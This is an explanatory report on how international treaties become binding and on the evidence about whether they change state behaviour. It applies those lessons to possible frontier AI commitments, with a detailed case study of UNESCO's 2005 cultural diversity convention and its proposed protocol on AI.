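# What existing international treaties reveal about negotiating binding AI commitments

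## What makes an international commitment binding?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments use treaties to fix borders, lower tariffs, ban weapons and limit pollution. They have recently begun to discuss whether to use them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their development. So far they have mostly issued voluntary declarations and collected promises from companies, though the Council of Europe opened a broadly worded AI convention for signature in 2024.

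Proposals for stronger AI commitments often copy an existing treaty. Some would send inspectors to data centres, as already happens at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because frontier developers depend on compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Others would begin with a general agreement and add numerical targets later, as governments did for the climate. How well either approach would transfer to AI depends a good deal on how it worked in the original treaties. Four cases have records long enough to examine: the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), the climate treaties (a convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015), and a 2005 convention on cultural diversity under UNESCO, the UN's agency for education,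 science and culture. The UNESCO convention affirms governments' right to support their own film, music and publishing.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on how states make, keep and leave treaties. The treaty needed 35 ratifications and took effect only in January 1980. In May 2026 it had 119 parties, not including the United States. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, reports that American courts and the executive branch still treat the Convention on many points as a statement of customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently out of a sense of legal duty. The guide also cites testimony that the Senate disagrees on some important points.

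### From a draft text to a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear test explosions, stalled at the last step before becoming binding.

Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and adopts a text only if no member formally objects. India objected, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. (Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a text needs the consent of every state that helped to draw it up or, at an international conference, of two thirds of the states present and voting.) Adoption settles only a treaty's wording. The vote bypassed India's veto over the text, but India has never signed the treaty.

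The next step is signature. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can sign without special authorization, and anyone else needs a document called full powers. For nearly all treaties with many members, signing does not yet commit the state to the duties in the text. It does create one modest duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which is to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until the state makes clear that it will not join. A signatory of the test ban that exploded a nuclear device would presumably breach that duty.

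People use the word "ratification" for two different events. In the domestic one, a parliament or cabinet approves the treaty under national rules, and the legislature passes any laws the treaty will require. In the international one, the government deposits a signed document, the instrument of ratification, with the treaty's official custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. Strictly, only the second is ratification, because it is the act by which a state agrees to take on the treaty's legal duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), domestic approval alone does not commit a state internationally. There is generally no deadline for ratifying. A state that never signed the treaty can accede instead, which has the same effect in a single step.

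Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it still has to enter into force. Drafters normally include a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only once a set number or type of states has ratified it. Among the examples in the United Nations handbook, the 1967 refugee protocol needed six states and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The 2010 cocoa agreement could take effect provisionally once at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of exports, and importing countries with 60 per cent of imports, had joined. Without such a clause, the default is that every negotiating state must consent to be bound before the treaty takes effect.

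The test ban has one of the strictest entry-into-force clauses, which requires all 44 states on an annexed list to ratify. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, it is still not in force because China, India, the United States and several others on the list have not ratified. The clause protects each state from being bound while a rival is not, but it also gives every state on the list a veto. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice if they considered requiring ratification by the states with the most compute. States can reduce the problem by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force, though by default any of them can stop at will.

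Once a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are its parties. An international body such as the EU can also be a party if the treaty allows it. Other states have no obligations under the treaty unless they consent.

### The two-thirds rule in the US Senate

Domestic approval is unusually demanding in the United States, where the Constitution lets the President make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the procedure begins in the Foreign Relations Committee, which can send a treaty to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty that has not been acted on remains pending when a Congress ends. President Clinton signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 and sent it to the Senate, which has never voted on it.

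If a treaty reaches the Senate floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification". Despite its name, the resolution only gives the President permission to ratify. With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. The test ban treaty won only 48 votes in 1999. Senators can also attach conditions that the President must accept in order to ratify.

Most American commitments never go through this procedure. Mulligan distinguishes treaties in the constitutional sense from executive agreements, which are equally binding in international law but don't need a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Some executive agreements are authorized by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and others rely on powers the President already has. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement through an executive agreement in 2016. President Trump withdrew from it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew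 again with effect from 27 January 2026.

The climate record gives little support to the idea that Senate approval makes a commitment last. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention, but the United States is due to leave it in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

Treaties put duties on states, but most frontier AI developers are companies, so each government would also have to impose those duties on them through its own law. In the United States, courts cannot enforce some treaty provisions until Congress legislates. A government that fails to legislate is still responsible for the breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules out domestic law as an excuse.

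### Reservations, breach and exit

A state that agrees with most of a treaty can try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular clauses for itself. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states may object, and a state that stays silent for twelve months counts as having accepted. If state A exempts itself from a clause, a state B that accepts the reservation need not honour that clause towards A either. Reservations make joining easier but reduce what a state commits to by joining. The biodiversity convention, the climate treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention all rule out reservations to their main articles.

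Parties must perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, but the default remedies for a breach are rather weak. After a serious breach of a treaty with many members, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of all the parties, as it might in disarmament.

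All of these are permissions to stop complying. That is a real threat in a trade deal, but in a ban on a dangerous weapon or a dangerous kind of AI training, the other parties would be responding to a violation by giving up the restrictions they wanted. General international law also lets injured states retaliate within limits, but anything more organised has to be written into the treaty. The term "enforcement" covers all such measures, whether against a party that breaks the rules or a state that stays outside the treaty.

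Leaving a treaty is usually easy, because most modern treaties have an exit clause. Under the test ban treaty's clause, a party may leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it is the only judge of whether they have. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice.

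### Binding and constraining

A commitment can be perfectly good law and still leave governments free to do as they like. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer a way to see why. They break the legal character of a commitment into three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, the authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and each can vary without the others. Their rough grading of some well-known agreements shows how many combinations governments have used:

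| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (1994) | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Convention for the protection of the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
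| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The 1992 climate convention has a clause that binds governments legally without constraining them much. It requires parties to act on greenhouse gas emissions, but only after considering "their specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances", so a government could do very little and still argue that it had complied.

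In the Helsinki Final Act, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War promised to give at least 21 days' notice of any military manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. The signatories stated that the document could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. A state that failed to give notice therefore broke no treaty, but every government could tell whether a notice had arrived.

Soft law usually means commitments that are not legally binding, or that are binding but too vague or weakly supervised to constrain states. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that soft law has advantages of its own and that states often prefer it to precise, binding rules with outside adjudication. An instrument's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. States often use the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duties, but the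 United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the 1984 British–Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty.

Precision can also be misleading. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while an exact limit of 55 changes nothing. The exact limit lacks depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave depth and compliance out of their three dimensions so that the scheme can be used to study whether legal form makes a difference. They do not claim to know that it does, at least where no strong third party is involved, but they observe that governments word their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments think it does.

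The 1985 ozone agreement in the table is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. The Montreal Protocol, the other ozone agreement in the table, added those details two years later. A protocol, in this sense, is a treaty that adds specific obligations to an earlier one. This method is faster because negotiators do not have to start from nothing each time. But states ratify a protocol separately, so a government can join the convention without accepting the protocol's numerical limits. The United States did this when it ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

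Between protocols, the parties keep a convention going by making decisions at a regular meeting called the conference of the parties, or COP. The climate convention held its thirty-first, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 197 nations were represented and that the United States sent no delegation.

### Why compare these four

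The main conventions in all four cases each have well over a hundred parties, so a shortage of members cannot explain why their results differ. Breadth of membership also includes whether the states whose conduct matters most have joined, and some have not. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention but never joined the biodiversity or cultural diversity conventions.

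The treaties differ more in what happens after ratification, especially in how compliance is checked, which ranges from self-reporting to inspection. Parties to the cultural diversity convention report on their own policies every four years and face no penalty for doing little. The biodiversity convention also relies mainly on national reports. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a committee could penalise a country that missed its emissions target, whereas the Paris Agreement has expert review but no penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, restricts chemical trade with non-members and allows cases to be referred to the UN Security Council. The treaties also cover different subjects, and governments were more willing to accept inspectors in chemical plants than in film-subsidy offices. These cases therefore cannot fully separate the effect of inspection from the effect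 of that willingness.

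## Do treaties change what governments do?

Researchers have statistically tested the effects of a few dozen treaties, and the results are mostly discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022) was the first systematic review of such tests across the different fields of international law.

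### The largest review of the evidence

Hoffman and Poirier, who work on public health, borrowed their method from medicine, where reviewers decide in advance which studies count and then try to collect all of them. Under their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, reviewers were to work in pairs and rate each study's risk of bias. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members. Only 82 were good enough, and reported their results in enough detail, to include in the meta-analysis, which combined the studies' results statistically.

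The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so Hoffman and colleagues could not simply average the results. They converted each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. An estimated 10 per cent cut in emissions with a standard error of 5 points would score 2, and so would a 1 per cent cut with a standard error of half a point. The pooled scores therefore show how consistently the evidence points in one direction, but not how many tonnes of pollution a treaty is likely to prevent.

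*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. The table combines these results with the treaty counts that CTV News reported from the study.

| Field | Treaties analysed | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistently positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
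| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable in any of the four fields |

"None measurable" means that the range of plausible values included zero. The sample had only five environmental treaties, so a real but modest effect could easily have been missed. Trade treaties did well even on outcomes that had little to do with trade. Among the studies of social outcomes and civil liberties, two of the largest intended effects were for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, which researchers linked to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

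The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the 250,000 or so in existence, though that total includes many agreements between two states, which the review left out. A more serious worry is that researchers study the treaties with good data on both members and non-members, and those treaties may differ from the rest.

### Enforcement, oversight and the trade exception

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four optional treaty features: transparency (parties share information), oversight (somebody monitors them), complaint procedures, and enforcement (sanctions such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body). In fields other than trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in those fields without enforcement mechanisms are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

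That advice goes further than the evidence allows, although the result is a good reason to look closely at sanctions. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had enforcement mechanisms. Both were environmental, and anything else they had in common could account for their better results. The definition of enforcement also changed between the published plan, which included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, and the final analysis, which used the narrower meaning.

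The finding on oversight matters for AI because inspection is a form of oversight, but the sample is again a poor guide. The review classes none of its security treaties as having enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for penalties, so the review presumably either leaves it out or classes it as having no enforcement. The review therefore provides very little evidence about a treaty that combines inspectors with penalties.

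Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, Poirier explains in *Do International Treaties Work?*, a short Nautilus interview. One likely reason is that countries can retaliate against a partner that breaks a trade deal, even if the text provides for no penalty. If a country raises its tariffs again, its partners can raise theirs, and exporters on both sides notice quickly. A ban on a dangerous kind of AI training would have no such built-in penalty.

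Poirier also reports that treaties with fewer members did better, especially those with fewer than about five. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that wording gets weaker as more governments have to agree on it. But the successful treaties came largely from economic bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of subject.

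Perhaps the strangest result is that studies found larger effects when they evaluated a treaty at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves, through press attention and contact between officials, change behaviour more than the legal duty that follows. It is also possible that governments sign after they have started to change course, in which case the treaty would get credit for a change that was already under way.

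### Two explanations of high compliance

International lawyers often observe that states mostly do what their treaties require. This can be consistent with a finding that treaties mostly fail, and the reason was central to a dispute in the 1990s.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties. They think this is more useful than the rival assumption that states break treaties whenever it benefits them. They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

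Their reasons come from how governments work. Officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they tend to follow existing ones. Ministries run on rules, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade sceptical colleagues. States also help write the treaties they join, after long arguments at home. The State Department drafted the American position on the 1985 ozone convention, and nine other bodies, including NASA and the budget office, had to clear it. A treaty negotiated this way already reflects much of what the government wants.

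When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think they are seldom cheating deliberately. Two governments may honestly read an ambiguous text differently. A poor country may lack the staff and equipment to do what it promised, and large social and economic changes take time in any country. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour clarifying rules, asking for reports and offering technical help. They doubt that military and economic sanctions work well, and such sanctions are costly and difficult to organise. They later called the attempt to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", in a passage that *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes.

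Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties and have done so with little enforcement. But they argue that this is often because governments write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance with such treaties can't show that more demanding ones would survive without penalties.

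Downs and colleagues argue that governments are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, which require larger changes in behaviour. Suppose a treaty requires a 2 per cent cut in industrial emissions, and a government could save 10 million dollars by quietly ignoring it. A likely penalty of 50 million would be more than enough to deter cheating. If the required cut is 30 per cent and cheating would save 500 million, the same penalty would be too small. States that want a deeper agreement therefore need stronger enforcement. Where selection is less of a problem and violations do occur, Downs and colleagues find that self-interest and enforcement both play significant roles.

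Chayes and Chayes give an example that helps their critics, in which states complied fully with a treaty that still failed at its purpose. They note that members of the international whaling convention kept to the catch quotas its commission had set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

At least outside trade, Hoffman and colleagues' results fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom better than Chayes and Chayes, because enforcement made a measurable difference and transparency and oversight did not. The support is thin, since only two treaties had enforcement. The review also left out money and technical help, which Chayes and Chayes would recommend when a government lacks capacity, from the four features it compared. The two sides may be right about different treaties. Technical help suits a health ministry without laboratories, but it is a poor answer for a government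 that is able to comply and expects to gain from cheating. The states with the most advanced AI industries are much more likely to be in the second position.

### A state that signs what it already does

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were describing a selection problem. States choose which treaties to join, and whatever leads them to join may also explain how they behave afterwards.

A treaty can have full compliance without changing what any government does. Suppose ten countries negotiate a ban on leaded petrol, and only the six that have already banned it ratify. A researcher would find leaded petrol in none of the parties and all of the non-parties, but the treaty would have caused none of that difference. Similarly, some of the compliance with an AI treaty that required developers to publish safety policies would not be due to the treaty, because several of the largest developers already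 publish them.

Comparing each country with its own past would avoid this mistake, since nothing changed in the six when they joined. But suppose a seventh country elects a government that plans to ban leaded petrol and joins the treaty as part of the same programme. Lead pollution falls soon after ratification, though it would have fallen without the treaty. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole improvement to the treaty.

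A treaty can also look worse than it is because of which governments join it. *More harm than good*, an article about the review in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, describes conflicting studies of the UN Convention Against Torture. One found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that signing made torture more likely. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments sign such treaties for quick political advantage, knowing they will face few consequences. If so, some of the apparent harm comes from the kind of government that signed, not from the treaty.

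The same doubt applies to the review's most alarming result, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, most of them within a few years of each other, so there are almost no countries outside it to compare the parties with.

### Attempts to correct for selection

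A well-known exchange about how to solve the problem concerned an International Monetary Fund rule. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that this was mainly because the governments that accepted it were already inclined to comply. She used a statistical model of the decision to accept, which allowed for influences researchers cannot observe, and found that acceptance itself had little effect.

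Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions about unobserved influences. They matched governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and got effects close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching can only pair countries on measured traits, which do not include a new government's private intentions.

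*Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2025) examined six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 and found that fine-particle air pollution fell more in member countries when the organisations performed better. Böhmelt used three kinds of statistical model, partly to account for countries choosing which organisations to join. A referee for the journal still objected that states choose which environmental treaties to join and that the treaties set targets members can reach. Controlling for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, does not account for a country that joins while its policy is already changing. Another referee pointed out that three of the six organisations were not mainly meant to reduce this kind of pollution.

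### What would have happened anyway

When nearly every state joins a treaty, researchers can compare members with a forecast instead of with non-members. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues did this in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, published before their review. They used trends in cigarette consumption from before the convention's adoption in 2003 to predict what would have happened without it, then compared the prediction with actual consumption. World consumption per adult was already falling, and the fall did not speed up significantly after 2003. However, people in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes per adult each year than forecast, while people in Asian and in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

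The method is reliable only if the old trend would have continued without the convention. But a forecast is needed, because without one a reader could take the falling world total as proof that the convention had worked.

Four conventions are too few for this kind of statistics to settle much, so the evidence has to come from studying each one in detail. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) used both methods for environmental agreements. They identified six ways in which goals such as the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit might change policy from a dataset of nearly 700 agreements, then studied individual cases to estimate how much difference the goals had made.

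To judge the effect of each of the four conventions, we need to compare what governments did with what they would have done without it. This requires knowing what they were doing before they joined and what more the treaty required. If their behaviour then changed, we need to check whether states outside the treaty changed in the same way, or whether the change continued an earlier trend. For the cultural diversity convention, the earlier behaviour is clear enough, because France and Canada, two of its leading advocates, had been subsidising their film industries and reserving airtime for national content long before 2005.

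## What has the widely ratified cultural diversity convention changed?

France and Canada wanted a treaty because trade law had begun to threaten their existing film subsidies and broadcasting quotas. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which started work in 1995, can rule that a government has broken its trade commitments and allow the complaining state to retaliate with tariffs. France had argued during the negotiations that created the WTO for a "cultural exception" that would keep culture outside ordinary trade rules, but the final agreements contained no general exemption. In 1997 Canada lost a WTO case brought by the United States over its restrictions on "split-run" magazines, Canadian editions of American titles that reused American articles and sold advertising space to Canadian firms.

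Mira Burri, a legal scholar at the University of Bern, describes UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* as a reaction to economic globalisation, particularly the WTO's enforceable rules. Negotiators finished it quickly, in about two years. UNESCO's members asked for a draft in October 2003, and 15 independent experts had one ready by the following May, according to the UN's legal history of the treaty, which accompanies a note by Ruiz Fabri. Government delegations revised the draft in three sessions. The General Conference, in which every UNESCO member has a vote, adopted it on 20 October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against. American officials argued that governments would use the text to justify trade barriers and to control what their citizens could read and watch.

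The convention entered into force on 18 March 2007, three months after the thirtieth ratification. By February 2026 it had 160 state parties plus the European Union, according to the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD, 2026), which represents artists, producers and publishers and campaigned for the treaty. The United States, the exporter that most worried the convention's founders, has never joined. UNESCO's monitoring report *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) found that the Americas accounted for 47 per cent of recorded exports of audiovisual services in 2022, most of it from North America.

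### Rights, duties and reports

The central articles of UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) give governments permission to support culture. In Article 5 the parties reaffirm their sovereign right to make cultural policy. Article 6 lists measures that a party "may" adopt, including public funding, support for independent producers, public service broadcasting and rules that give domestic works a place in the home market, so a government that adopts none of them is not in breach. Article 7 goes slightly further. It says parties "shall endeavour" to create an environment in which people can make and enjoy their own culture and have access to other people's, but it would be very hard to prove that a government had not tried.

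The convention's firmest duty, under Article 9, is to report to UNESCO every four years. Between 2021 and 2024, 121 of the 158 parties did so. Officials designed the monitoring system "to share, not compare", in the words of an early report that UNESCO still quotes. The system collects examples of policy, and nobody visits a country to check its report.

Article 16 requires more of rich countries, which "shall facilitate" cultural exchange by giving preferential treatment to artists, goods and services from developing countries. In practice this could mean easier visas or better access to their markets. UNESCO finds that they have done little of this. About 96 per cent of developed countries help their own artists to work abroad, but only 38 per cent make it easier for artists from developing countries to come in. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict. Wealthy parties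 have mostly neglected the one article that would require them to change an existing policy, such as visa rules, and the convention gives nobody the power to make them comply.

Article 18 set up an International Fund for Cultural Diversity, but parties need only "endeavour" to make voluntary contributions. Since 2010 the fund has supported 164 projects in 76 countries, including 71 projects in Africa. These benefits would probably not have existed without the treaty, though IFCCD describes the fund's resources as limited and fragile.

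The convention was meant to protect cultural policy from trade law, so its most important clause is Article 20, which covers its relationship to other treaties. The article's two paragraphs are in tension. In the first, parties agree to take the convention into account when they interpret their other treaties, "without subordinating" it to any of them. The second reads: "Nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as modifying rights and obligations" under those other treaties. A government that has promised at the WTO to open its film market must therefore still open it.

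Article 25 sets out how parties settle disputes. The two governments negotiate first, and can then jointly ask a third party to mediate. If that fails, either can turn to a conciliation commission, whose proposal both must "consider in good faith" but need not accept. A state can also opt out of conciliation when it joins. No party appears to have used the procedure. It is difficult to accuse another government of breaching duties this loose, and a government with a serious complaint about trade in films or books can go to a much stronger tribunal at the WTO.

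### China's defence at the WTO

The United States turned to that tribunal in April 2007, weeks after the convention entered into force, requesting consultations with China over Chinese controls on foreign publications and entertainment. Among other restrictions, China let only state-owned companies import books, newspapers, films, DVDs and music, although it had promised when it joined the WTO to open importing to all enterprises, including foreign ones.

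China relied on an exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for measures "necessary to protect public morals". It argued that cultural goods carry values, so the state needed importers it could trust to screen them. In support, it cited the 2005 convention and UNESCO's earlier, non-binding declaration on cultural diversity. According to a commentary published by York University in Canada, no country had relied on either text in a WTO dispute before.

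經貿法訊 (2011), a trade law newsletter from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, describes other governments' objections. Australia argued that books have cultural value there too, but that it could not control all book imports in the name of public morals without showing a connection between that value and its standards of right and wrong. It also agreed with the United States that Article 20 prevents anyone from reading the convention as changing China's WTO obligations. South Korea added that WTO panels have no authority to add to or reduce the rights and duties in WTO agreements.

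The panel examined 17 Chinese measures and found that 15 broke WTO commitments, according to *Trading Cultures*, an academic article on the case. China appealed on several points, including public morals. In *China – Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services* (2009), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that China could in principle use the public morals exception against this kind of claim. But it found that the restrictions on importers were not "necessary", because Chinese officials could screen the content themselves and let any company import it.

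The dispute was therefore decided on an exception inside trade law. The convention was at most background, because Article 20 ruled out using it to override WTO duties and the United States, which was not a party, was not bound by it. WTO members adopted the rulings in January 2010, and IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report On US-China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) reported that China was expected to let foreign distributors import without going through state-owned channels. China settled the film part of the dispute in 2012 by agreeing to admit more foreign films each year. The convention did not stop trade law from partly changing Chinese cultural policy.

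This was an unfavorable test for the convention, since China was defending a state import monopoly that served censorship. A subsidy for independent film-makers might have received more sympathy. But the countries that wanted the convention most already had better protection. The EU and Canada declined to make WTO commitments on audiovisual services in the 1990s, which left them free to keep broadcasting quotas with or without a UNESCO treaty.

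### Evidence that the convention made a difference

Supporters of the convention can argue that it has had an effect elsewhere, such as on later trade agreements. In Article 21, parties promise to promote its principles in other international forums, and some have. The EU's 2010 trade agreement with South Korea has a protocol on cultural cooperation that builds on the convention. But UNESCO found that only about eight of the 269 trade agreements it counted since 2005, or 3 per cent, mention the convention explicitly.

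That count probably misses some influence, because a government can exclude culture from a trade deal without naming the convention. But the convention isn't responsible for every exclusion. Canada obtained a cultural exemption in its free trade agreement with the United States in the late 1980s, well before the convention existed.

The figures on national policy look much better. Since reporting began in 2012, UNESCO's staff have identified more than 8,100 relevant measures, such as film funds and artist residencies. Every country that reported in the latest round has a ministry or agency for culture with its own budget, and 85 per cent of parties have digital strategies for culture. The share of parties with an institution that collects cultural statistics rose from 62 to 81 per cent between the last two rounds.

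The reports don't show how much of this would have happened without the convention, because governments describe their own policies and there is no comparison with countries outside the treaty. France, for example, has had a culture ministry since 1959, decades before the convention. The reports count any measure a party lists, whatever the reason for adopting it, and only a quarter of the listed measures for building culture into sustainable development have been evaluated. Several contributors to the UNESCO report recommend more demanding indicators, partly because so many parties already answer "yes" to the existing ones.

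The rise in statistical capacity is perhaps the most believable effect. Parties need such data to write their reports, UNESCO trains national teams to produce them, and the increase came mostly after that training began. But the mix of reporting countries changes from round to round, which could account for some of the improvement.

The evidence on spending and trade is mixed. Average public spending on culture worldwide is below 0.6 per cent of GDP and has been falling, although developing countries have increased theirs since 2018. World trade in cultural goods doubled between 2005 and 2023, to 254 billion dollars. Developing countries' share of exports rose from 42 to 46 per cent between 2019 and 2023. UNESCO also reports that the parties' combined share of exports grew from about 76 per cent in 2007 to about 80 per cent in 2023, and interprets this as a sign of growing alignment with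 the convention's aims. But China alone supplied 19 per cent of the 2023 total, and its exports of most other goods, which the convention does not cover, also boomed in the same period. The poorest countries, which Articles 14 and 16 were supposed to help, still account for very little of the trade.

There is little independent statistical evidence of the convention's effects. The large review of treaty effects by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues had no category for culture, and UNESCO, which administers the treaty, also produces most of the figures. The convention seems to have given culture ministries a regular meeting, a modest fund, shared data and an argument to use against their own trade ministries, but there is little sign that it made governments do anything they were reluctant to do.

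### The proposed protocol on AI

The parties are now considering a protocol with firmer duties on digital platforms and AI. A group of 18 experts selected by UNESCO's secretariat recommended one in December 2024. IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) lists the seven legal options that the conference of the parties considered in June 2025. Four were non-binding, including a declaration and an action plan, and the binding ones included an amendment and a protocol. The conference asked for more study and decided to update the convention's operational guidelines, which advise governments on how to apply it.

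The Intergovernmental Committee, a group of 24 elected parties, met in Paris on 17–20 February 2026 and agreed to recommend that the conference of the parties adopt an additional protocol, IFCCD reported. Support was nearly unanimous and included the governments of Canada and Québec, according to CDCE (2026), a coalition of Canadian cultural organisations. IFCCD and CDCE had both lobbied for this outcome, but press coverage reports the same level of support. *AI: UNESCO wants to rearm the Convention on Cultural Diversity* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes the decision as a vote to develop a protocol, which is probably safer, since no agreed text seems to exist yet. *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (ECCD, 2026), a press release from the European coalitions, urges the European Commission to invest more in the work.

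The campaigners' proposals are for now the best guide to what the protocol is likely to contain. IFCCD proposes that it cover generative AI, how easily people can find local works online, linguistic diversity and the transparency of digital platforms. Its members also want AI developers to get creators' permission, pay them and disclose training data. The federation cites a study for CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, that estimated 24 per cent of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties, so they have a direct interest in licensing rules.

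Rules on training data would affect frontier developers, possibly at considerable cost. But the proposal concerns culture and the people who make it. It does not address dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and it would not limit compute or require safety tests before release. The federation wants the protocol to stay strictly within the convention's field and not encroach on other organisations' work. UNESCO's broader 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is not binding.

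The conference of the parties is due to make the next decision in 2027, more than two years after the experts made their recommendation. Further approvals within the UN system would be needed before states could begin to ratify it. The revised guidelines are also not due to take effect until 2027, according to the International Publishers Association.

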